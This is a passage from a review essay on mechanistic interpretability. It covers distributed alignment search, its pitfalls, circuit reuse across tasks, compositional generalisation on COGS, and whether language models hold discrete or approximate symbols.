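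Patching takes its vectors from the network's run on another input. Steering adds a vector, which researchers often compute by averaging the activations for inputs with some property. Neither method requires a theory of how the vector is built, but a constituent edit does, because the fitted formula has to predict how the activations for two inputs will differ.

Zhang and McCoy tested such a prediction directly in ModernBERT, an embedding model. When they changed a sentence's subject from one noun to another, the vector shifted similarly across sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the shifts. The similarity between these shifts and the one predicted by the formula was 0.94.

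Distributed alignment search (DAS), a more direct approach, starts with an algorithm that the network might be carrying out. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might include a variable that is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. This variable is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the 1 were replaced with the 0 while the algorithm was adding 27 + 64, it would give 81 instead of 91.

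To look for this variable, DAS runs the network on both sums, rotates the two activation vectors to a new set of axes, and copies one or more coordinates from the second vector into the first. It then rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network gives 81 for this pair and the algorithm's answer for other pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of new pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

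DAS is therefore trained to make its interventions succeed. DISCOVER, the method used for the constituent edits, is trained only to reproduce the network's vectors, so the edits test a prediction that could have failed.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the network's entire vector at the same place, which involves no training. In six small language models, the single direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than the entire vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one film-review task, copying the entire vector for a verb shifted the output 9% as far as changing the whole input did, while copying only the DAS direction shifted it 86% as far.

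Part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole vector if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. If one part shifts the output by 3 and the rest shifts it by −2, copying the whole vector shifts it by only 1. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it favours the part that shifts the output by 3. At the last vector before the output, the DAS intervention typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the true effect, the intervention's effect was typically within about 3% of the true one.

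DISCOVER's training does not reward large effects, so its edits should be less prone to this error. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing any learned intervention with a copy of the whole vector. For constituent edits, this would mean copying in GPT-OSS-20b's real vectors for the target sentence. Zhang and McCoy's patching experiments come close to such a check, though on simpler sentences. In those experiments, predicted differences had nearly the same effect as real ones.

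### Effects through paths the network doesn't use

An intervention can also succeed by sending information along a path that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input. In one such network, the first unit copies the input but has no outgoing connections. The second is always 0 but would affect the output with a weight of 2 if it were active. The third copies the input and passes it to the output with a weight of 1.

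For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, although the first two units don't affect the output in normal operation. The patch works because the first unit varies with the input and changing the second unit changes the output.

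Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using such inactive directions isn't necessarily a fault, since a genuine representation doesn't have to be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues argue in *Parasite Features* that the problem extends beyond inactive directions. They prove that a linear map can connect almost any two directions in this way if one clearly separates two kinds of input and the other controls the output. Both directions can be active in normal operation and still be unrelated.

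To demonstrate this, they looked for a rule that no competent language model would follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). In Pythia-1b, a slightly more flexible version of DAS found a "feature" that behaved this way. Swapping it between sentences changed which verb form the model gave a higher probability, even though the model's verb choices don't normally depend on gender.

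The more worrying case is the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers had thought Llama-3.1-8B might really use. Ordinary DAS could not find the carry reliably, but the more flexible version could. Erasing the two dimensions that the flexible version used reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably doesn't use those dimensions, though this isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry should not do.

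This problem is less likely to affect constituent edits, because nothing in the fit favors combining unrelated directions. The fit derives the vector for "spy as subject" from differences among real activations, so an edit should produce roughly the activation the network would have produced for the other sentence. But the "spy as subject" vector includes everything that changes when "spy" is the subject. The edit will still work if the model uses only a small part of that vector, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model uses the whole constituent.

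### When the map is too flexible

DAS normally uses rotations, which assumes that the network codes its variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this assumption, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under conditions that mostly seem mild. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different vectors and that, for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it.

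If every input has its own vector, the vector identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. For each combination of inputs, it returns a vector that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires, whatever the network normally computes.

The experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. A nonlinear map achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights, where chance would be about 50%. In another task, Pythia models had to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task.

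One reply is to limit how flexible the map can be. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known at the time to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. These findings make linear maps a sensible default, but the restriction isn't enough by itself, because a linear map found the false gender rule.

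Another check is to test the map on new data. In the names task, a nonlinear map failed on names that had not appeared in its training, as a lookup table would. This check is good at detecting memorisation but can miss other errors. The false gender rule worked on new sentences, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests of factual prompts, the inflated effects persisted on new prompts in 223 of 224 cases. An intervention that shifts every input in the same way will generalise whether or not the network normally uses it.

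DISCOVER has both kinds of protection, since its formula is restrictive and most of its fits passed the withheld-pair tests. Those tests assess the code itself, though, and the edits are the evidence on whether the network uses it.

### More than one explanation that fits

Even with perfect interventions, several explanations may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation.

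Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the task without the rest, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

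Next they started from the algorithm, as DAS does. They tested two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for units that could act as each gate. They found 159 ways to match units to gates with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore could not show which algorithm the network used, or where. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

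As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match between an algorithm and their units. Some of the circuit interpretations may differ only trivially, because a circuit with a few harmless extra connections counts as a separate circuit. But the two algorithms for XOR are conflicting accounts of what the network computes.

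Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that incompatible explanations can pass the same intervention tests. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough, and the constituent edits already give precise control over some of GPT-OSS-20b's answers. The problem matters more for the claim that a network contains particular symbols, because if two incompatible sets of variables pass the same tests, those tests give no reason to prefer one set.

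It is uncertain how far the problem extends to language models. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off at about four gates. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks with the same weights, which could rule out many alternative explanations. However, a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

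## Are the same patterns reused in new tasks and combinations?

A network can reuse a pattern on another input, a component in another task, or a known element in a position where it has never seen that element. The earlier measurements of how often interactions recur concern reuse on other inputs, which a network could achieve just by responding similarly to similar inputs. Similarity is a less likely explanation when a network uses one component for two unrelated tasks or handles a known word correctly in a new position.

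### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran an early test for reuse in a network's weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, they trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty makes the mask delete every weight that a chosen subtask doesn't need, so the remaining weights are the part of the network that performs the subtask. Inverting the mask deletes that part and shows what the rest can do.

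In one experiment, a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each. Each sum had its own input and output units. A network that reused what it learned would learn addition once and send both pairs of numbers through the same weights.

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
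| Feedforward | those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | those needed for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | those needed for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Deleting the weights used to add one pair of numbers had little effect on adding the other pair, so the networks had learned addition twice. In other networks, which had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the data entered and left than on whether the operation was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse one adder, a network must bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, using weights that also have to transform the data.

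The training did not reward using fewer components, and two separate adders may have been easier to learn. Routing is also easier in a transformer, because it applies the same weights to every token and its attention heads can move information between tokens.

However, the researchers also tested a transformer and an LSTM on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained each network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask to delete the weights that weren't needed for a selection of commands that left some combinations out. The masked networks did much worse on the omitted combinations, although the same rules apply. When the omitted commands were the ones combining "jump" with other words, the mask deleted almost half of the LSTM's output weights for "JUMP". The researchers concluded that the networks had learned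 separate weights for particular combinations. The method may exaggerate this, since the mask also deletes weights that are merely redundant for the commands it is trained on.

### Looking for single steps

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used a masking method similar to that of Csordás and colleagues to look for parts of a network that each carry out one step of a task. Csordás and colleagues had not looked for such parts, for example one that repeats whatever "twice" applies to. The networks in *Break It Down* had to find the odd one out among four images. In each of the other three, one shape was both inside another and touching it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn one template for the combination. If it checks them separately, deleting the part for "inside" should leave its ability to check "touching" mostly intact.

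In ResNet image networks and a small BERT language model, the results mostly suggested separate parts. They were less clear for a rule that combined whether shapes touched with how many there were. The network handled touching in a small, separable part, but its handling of number was more spread out. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those of networks with random weights. Pretraining made the parts more reliably separable in the language model but not in the image networks.

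These results show that a network can divide a task into steps, but not that it reuses those steps. Each network learned only one rule, so it had no other task in which to reuse the part for "inside".

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, came closer to testing reuse. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings, such as copying, repeating and reversing, and found a circuit for each. Several circuits, including the ones for repeating a string and for swapping its first and last symbols, also worked well for copying. Some of this overlap comes from the choice of tasks, because repeating a string means copying it twice. They also combined circuits into new ones that accounted for the model's behaviour on more complex tasks. However, the model had trained on combinations of the operations, so this did not test combinations that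 were new to it.

### One circuit for names and colours

The best-known example of reuse in language models involves the circuit from Boleda's example, in which the model must answer "Mary" because "John" has already appeared twice. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares this circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the one for a question about coloured objects. In that second task, the model might have to give the colour of the pencil after reading a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

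In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), others pass on a signal about it, and "mover" heads copy the answer. The signal differs, because inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the name task, while "content gatherer" heads pass them information about the object in the question in the colour task.

Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of this size would share only about two heads. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap, since a circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shared essentially nothing with the names circuit.

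The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does for names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also responded as expected from the names circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it shows that the connection between the two kinds of head works the same way in a different task.

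### Shared parts without a shared algorithm

Two tasks can also depend on the same component because every task needs it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this explanation on six tasks, including addition, logic, the names task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They searched for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary units between the attention layers).

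Each task's circuit was consistent across prompts, with a median of 88.6% of the components for a single prompt belonging to the circuit for the whole task. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method for finding circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

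Circuits made of individual MLP units, by contrast, were specific to a task but not stable within it. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit, but only about 4% of the units important for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Neither level of description therefore gave parts both stable within a task and specific to it. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

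Li and Subramani conclude that shared components need not mean a shared algorithm. This is a fair objection to studies that report only overlap, but it applies less to Merullo and colleagues' comparison of names and colours. They counted only attention heads, so MLP blocks could not inflate the overlap, and they also checked what the heads did.

In grammar, reuse is more a matter of degree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the activation vectors) that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The three kinds of agreement they examined (between subject and verb, determiner and noun, and pronoun and antecedent) shared 15–23% of these units with one another, compared with 6–8% for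 other phenomena and about 1% by chance. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the effect ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. So agreement seems to be a real category for these models, but most units for one kind of agreement are not shared with the others. Even the shared units may not perform the same operation each time.

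The same component may play different roles in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters identical facts about which points in a graph are connected, and changed only the question. The influence of selected attention heads on later parts of the model changed with the question. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers could also switch which fact the model read by editing its activations, without changing the written instruction, and the same heads then responded to a different fact.

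This doesn't rule out a reusable primitive. A head that reads whichever fact the question is about has one role, just as the retrieval heads in Llama copy whichever token fills the predicted variable. But the heads' effects on later heads also changed, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed role. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted those effects with 53.6% less squared error in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen, when they used measurements from the current task instead of an average over both tasks.

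Other recent results are also mixed. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how models tend to follow material in the prompt. Searches based on different relations returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core that also worked for other relations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language used some of the same heads. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may have handled the answer rather than the reasoning.

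### Known words in new positions

For a known element in a new position, the standard test has been COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, designed to have deliberate gaps in its training data. A network reads an English sentence and writes a logical formula for its meaning. There are 21 kinds of gap, including these:

| Gap | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A noun moves from subject to object | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
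| A described noun moves from object to subject | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
| Clauses nest more deeply | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |

Small transformers and LSTMs trained only on COGS were 96–99% accurate on new sentences of familiar kinds but averaged 16–35% on combinations left out of training. They did worse on new sentence structures than on familiar words in new places. The test is demanding because a word like "hedgehog" appears in just one training example. But many other nouns appear as both subject and object, so a network that had learned a general rule about nouns could have applied it to "hedgehog".

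Some of the errors have little to do with meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect the scores. In COGS, for example, the formula labels each thing with the position of its word in the sentence. The formula for a deeply nested sentence may therefore need position numbers the network has rarely or never produced.

Transformers can represent a solution to this kind of task, but ordinary training on COGS doesn't usually find it. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) hand-wrote a program in a language equivalent to a transformer. On a variant of COGS, the program scored 92% on one kind of gap and 100% on all the others.

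Better training helps models recombine what they have learned. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining improved results on both SCAN and COGS, even when the pretraining text was computer code or contained no English. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), meta-learning, in which models practise combining across many tasks, raises transformers above 70% on the hardest parts of both benchmarks. Other methods score nearly perfectly but need extra training data or a changed architecture.

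Pretraining also makes the results harder to interpret. A model trained on much of the internet has seen "hedgehog" as both subject and object, so COGS no longer tests whether it can use the word in a new role. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), the scores of pretrained models dropped drastically when the test words were replaced with words absent from pretraining, while models without pretraining were unaffected. This suggests that the original scores overstated how well the pretrained models could combine words in new ways, though the new words may also have been harder because the models had no well-trained vectors for them.

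*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) still describes large language models as unreliable on new combinations of familiar parts. But its own contribution is an analysis of COGS. The low scores from 2020 came from networks with about 10 million parameters, so they are not evidence about the strongest current models.

### Compositional vectors, poor generalisation

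The failures on COGS are puzzling given the evidence for tensor product representations. If a network represents "hedgehog as object" by combining a vector for "hedgehog" with one for the object role, it should be able to represent that pair even if the pair never appeared in training.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for the combinations they meet in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older word-embedding model. Suppose "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 2), "king" is (4, 1) and "queen" is (4, 3). Then king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (4, 3), which is "queen". These numbers are simplified to show the principle. The real vectors follow such patterns only roughly, and later researchers have questioned the finding.

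If "queen" never occurred in the training text, a researcher could still calculate that its vector should be (4, 3). But word2vec is a lookup table, so the row for "queen" would be missing or contain arbitrary numbers. Training produced the regular arrangement of the other words, and no part of the model can use it to calculate a missing vector.

This is compatible with DISCOVER's success on withheld pairs, because the networks had trained on those pairs and only the researchers' formula had to generalise.

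A transformer processes "hedgehog" with the same weights in any position, so it is not a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues use the lookup table only as an illustration and leave open whether something similar happens in more complex networks. The SCAN experiments suggest one way it could. Csordás and colleagues point out that two computations can use the same units but different weights. A network could therefore produce regularly structured vectors while using partly separate weights for each combination, and it would then lack the weights for a new combination.

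Networks sometimes succeed at new combinations. The network trained on short programs handled unfamiliar pairings of variables and digits, but it had seen each variable and each digit in many other pairings. Li and Webb's networks likewise learned an abstract rule only when tokens could change position. "Hedgehog" in COGS is an intermediate case, because other nouns change position but "hedgehog" does not. How many different positions a network has seen an element in may therefore matter as much as how the network encodes it.

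### How to test the explanation

A direct test would withhold some pairs from the network's training, not just from the fit. Researchers could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit a tensor product representation to the pairs it did see, and calculate the vector for the missing pair. They could then compare this vector with the one the network's encoder produces, and give the calculated vector to the decoder.

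| Encoder's vector for the new pair | Decoder's answer from the calculated vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the calculated one | Correct | The encoder never learned to produce the new pair, as McCoy and colleagues suggest |
| Close to the calculated one | Wrong | The code extends to the new pair, but the decoder can't use it |
| Far from the calculated one | Wrong | The regular code may not extend beyond familiar pairs, or both parts may be at fault |

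If the encoder's vector were close and the decoder's answer correct, the network would probably generalise, and there would be no failure to explain. Repeating the test while increasing the number of training sentences that contain "hedgehog" would show whether the encoder gradually or suddenly learns to produce the new pair.

Another approach is to check whether networks with more regular representations generalise better. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports a link between more regular representations and better generalisation.

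So far, there is evidence of reuse across tasks in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but much of what the tasks share seems to be general-purpose mechanisms. The best evidence that two tasks use the same operation comes from GPT-2 Medium, a far smaller model. There is clear evidence of reuse in new positions only in small networks trained on controlled data, and only when that data was varied enough. Llama-3.1 70B's success with patterns of random tokens suggests that large models can also place arbitrary items in new positions, though that task required only copying. A harder test would introduce an invented noun only as a subject, then ask the model to interpret sentences in which the noun is the object.

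## Are the patterns discrete or only approximately so?

Few of the results so far are exact. The edits to single constituents in GPT-OSS-20b worked about 90% of the time, and the heads in Llama that carry variables also carry some information about the tokens. Either these networks contain exact symbols and the methods for finding them are imperfect, or they contain something that only resembles symbols.

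### Limitivism

Smolensky's position, called limitivism, is midway between the eliminative and implementational ones. On this view, a network behaves increasingly like a symbol system as certain quantities approach an extreme, but no real network reaches that extreme. Smolensky compares this to how Newton's laws emerge from modern physics in the limit of heavy, slow bodies. Strictly speaking, Newton's laws are false, but they are the only workable explanation of most everyday motion.

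The quantities he lists include the number of units, the strength of the connections, the time available for learning, and the overlap between stored vectors, which has to shrink to zero. To illustrate connection strength, suppose an attention head should copy "ks" and not "ixe", and its relevance scores for the two are 1 and 0. The usual formula turns these scores into weights of 73% and 27%, so the head passes on a blend. If stronger connections raise the difference between the scores to 5, the weight on "ks" is 99.3%, and with a difference of 10 it is 99.995%. The weight on "ixe" never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter.

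The three positions lead to different expectations about errors. On the implementational view, any mismatch between a network and its symbolic description means that the researcher has the wrong description or a poor measuring tool. On the eliminative view, a symbolic description that fits does so by coincidence, so it may not keep fitting. Limitivism predicts systematic mismatches, which should be worst under conditions researchers can specify and should shrink as the network nears the limit.

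Touretzky, a critic of Smolensky, raised the case of a thermostat whose switch bounces for a moment when the temperature crosses the set point. Smolensky replied that a good theory would derive the rule "on below the set point" as an approximation from equations for the bouncing. It would also cover how long the bouncing obscures the rule and when the rule fails altogether, for example if the temperature swings too fast for the switch to settle. Ideally, a limitivist account of a language model would do the same for the model's symbolic rules.

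### Better than the original

McCoy and colleagues see support for limitivism in a surprising result from their work on full stops. They trained a decoder to rebuild sentences from a language model's vectors, then gave it fitted tensor product representations (TPRs) instead. For grammatically complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder rebuilt 71% of sentences word for word from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones, even though it had never seen a fitted vector in training.

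Their explanation is that the real vectors follow a TPR structure only approximately. The decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes mistakes where the real vectors deviate from it, while the fitted vectors follow it exactly. Suppose "cats as subject" contributes 0.4 to some number in one sentence, 1 in another and 1.6 in a third, and the decoder recognises it only above 0.5. A fit that minimises squared error would contribute about 1 every time, so the decoder would always recognise it.

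However, the fit may be removing unrelated information rather than imprecision in the symbols. The model also uses a full stop's vector to predict what comes next, so the vector may contain an exact TPR along with other information that confuses the decoder. In that case, the implementational position could still be right.

A less favourable reading is that the formula supplies structure that the model's vector lacks. The researchers build each fitted vector by giving the formula the correct words and their positions, so if the real vector for a long sentence had lost an adjective, the fitted vector would still include it. Bidirectional roles also give each word's distance from both ends of the sentence, so the formula encodes the sentence's length with every word.

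This can't be the full explanation, because roles based on grammar did much worse with the same correct words. The decoder also couldn't have learned to read adjectives that were never in its training vectors. But the information could be missing from many of the vectors it decoded incorrectly.

Some further experiments would help to separate these readings:

- Train a larger decoder on more of the real vectors. If its accuracy rose to 96%, the information was there all along. If it stalled well below that, the formula was probably adding some.
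- Take the sentences that the decoder got wrong, and compare each real vector with the fitted vectors for the correct sentence and for near misses, such as the same sentence with two words swapped. A blurred code should still be closest to the correct sentence.
- Subtract the fitted vector from the real one and see where the remainder lies. If it lies in directions that the fitted word-position pairs don't use, the symbols themselves could be exact. A well-trained decoder should learn to ignore such directions, though, so the large gap in accuracy suggests that some of the remainder overlaps with the code for the words.

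Even if McCoy and colleagues interpret the result correctly, it shows an approximation but not a limit, because the comparison doesn't vary anything that would bring the network closer to one. They leave open which limit is relevant, and their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size and zero noise. Limitivism is hard to refute unless one of these is chosen. A direct test would vary one of them and check whether the gap between real and fitted vectors closes.

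### Networks that count

A study of counting comes closer to such a test. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens followed by a trigger token, then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. No token stood for a number. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and analysed networks that were more than 99% accurate.

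One program for this task keeps a variable for the phase and a single count that goes up during the first phase and down during the second. Another keeps a separate count for each phase and stops when the counts are equal. Grant and colleagues looked for these variables with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation that allows a variable to be swapped between two runs. If a network with five responses left receives a count of three from another run, it should produce three more and stop.

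In recurrent networks (GRUs and LSTMs) that used different tokens for the two phases, the swaps matched the up-and-down count best. The count was spread over many units. In one LSTM, two units visibly followed it, but swapping only those two gave the right behaviour 39.9% of the time.

The count was not fully discrete, either. The failure rate for swaps rose fairly smoothly as the counts got larger or farther apart. In an ordinary program, replacing 3 with 17 works as well as replacing 3 with 4. Grant and colleagues compare the rise in failures with the size and distance effects in human judgements of number. The resemblance is loose, because distance has the opposite effect in people, who find numbers that are far apart easier to compare.

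Some of the grading may come from the method. A sequence of 20 tokens also passes through every smaller count, so both the networks and the DAS rotation were trained more on small numbers. Training the rotation on every count equally often would show how much of the effect comes from the networks. The grading rarely affected ordinary behaviour, since the networks nearly always stopped at the right place. In a plot of one small LSTM, the count changed in steps much like integers, but the value for the phase also shifted somewhat with the count.

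GRUs with more units generally matched the up-and-down program better, as limitivism predicts, though narrower ones could also solve the task. Grant and colleagues suggest that two variables are more likely to lie at right angles in a larger space, which would be an example of Smolensky's shrinking overlap. But a DAS rotation can find only variables that are at right angles, so the wider networks may also have been easier to measure. The match improved as the networks learned the task and then changed little with further training, so there was little sign of a limit in training time.

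When a small change to the task made both phases use the same token, the rotation gave no good match between the GRUs and either program. In one GRU, the activation vector moved along a line during the first phase, then jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the number of tokens. A third program, written to resemble this behaviour, still matched only 58.1% of the time.

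A linear map that doesn't require right angles raised the match above 95% for both of the original programs. Both programs can match because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. With this map, the swaps gave precise control over the network but didn't show which variables it used.

Two-layer transformers solved the task without a running count. At each step they seemed to add up the tokens again, counting each initial token as +1 and each response as −1. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's latest activation vector after the first layer with one from another sequence, its behaviour usually did not change (96.4% of the time in one version of the task). They also proved that a transformer needs another attention layer for every step of a running count, so two layers are not enough. The same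 behaviour can therefore come from a graded variable, from a state that fits no simple program, or from a sum with no stored count.

### Discrete triggers and graded effects

By definition, an interaction in Zhang and colleagues' formula is either on or off, but its effect can be any real number, and the method calculates that effect separately for each input. The interaction between "green" and "hand" might add 1.2 to the score in one sentence and 0.7 in another. An interaction is therefore more like weighted evidence than a rule that always gives the same conclusion.

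Instead of masking a word completely, researchers could fade it, for example by moving its embedding halfway towards the baseline. This could distinguish the two small networks that produced the same binary "green hand" pattern with different internal units. With both words at half strength, the network with a single special unit adds 1.2 × max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 for the pair, while the network with squaring units adds 0.3 × 1² − 0.3 × 0² = 0.3. With "green" at full strength and "hand" at half, both add 0.6, which is half of what they add when both words are at full strength, so neither network simply switches the pattern on or off.

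The researchers' choice of threshold would hardly matter if there were a clear gap between large and small effects. If ten effects were at least half as large as the strongest and all the others were below 1% of it, any threshold between 1% and 50% would pick out the same ten. But if each effect were 80% as large as the one before, a threshold of 10% would give 11 patterns, 5% would give 14 and 1% would give 21, with no clear reason to prefer any of these counts.

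The published results don't suggest a clean gap between salient and negligible effects. With a lower threshold, Li and Zhang needed longer dictionaries to reach similar coverage. To match the masked scores closely, Zhang and colleagues used the 100 strongest effects for each input. That was more than the average number of salient effects in any model, so the match included some effects they had counted as negligible. Plotting the number of patterns against the threshold would show whether any model has a flat stretch, which would indicate a natural cut-off.

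The role-filler experiments also assume discreteness, because the fitted formula treats each word as either fully in a role or not in it at all. TPRs don't require this. McCoy and colleagues mention Gradient Symbol Systems, in which a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers, or a filler can have a blend of roles. In "the frightened child", "frightened" could be 60% verb and 40% adjective. Fitting such weights to a network would test whether they cluster near 0 and 1.

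### Noise or an advantage

McCoy and colleagues think that departures from exact symbols may be useful because they could let a network combine strict structure with fuzzy statistical knowledge. Boleda similarly argues that models are about as discrete as each part of language requires. Most of the near-discrete units and heads found so far deal with grammar, where symbolic theories have also done best, while codes for word meaning are much more spread out. But she acknowledges that researchers have studied areas other than grammar much less, so the pattern may partly reflect where they have looked.

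One of her examples shows how a soft switch can help. When researchers changed the activation of a single unit in a translation model, the Spanish for "the interested parties" went from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados". Both are correct, but the second refers to political parties. An exact switch for gender would have changed the endings and kept the noun, whereas the model's output used a different, masculine noun.

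Inexact codes also tend to use the same component for several purposes and to include backups. Boleda cites an analysis of GPT-2 Small in which about 90% of attention heads responded to several unrelated properties. When other researchers removed heads from the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", backup heads partly compensated. This redundancy makes a network more robust than a conventional program, which may fail completely if one line is missing.

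Graded units may also be easier to train. Training adjusts each weight using the slope of the error, which is how much the error changes when the weight changes slightly. A perfect switch is flat on either side of its jump, so the weights feeding into it get no training signal. The S-shaped sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at its midpoint but only about 0.007 at an input of 5, where its output is 0.993. The closer a unit gets to being a switch, the weaker the signal that could push it further. This may be one reason trained networks only approximate exact symbols.

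*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) approaches the issue through human thought, using David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level). Language, code and mathematics are largely symbolic, so symbols help to describe the problems that people and language models face. The procedure may only approximate the symbolic solution. McCoy, a coauthor, goes further in later work and places approximate symbols in the procedure too.

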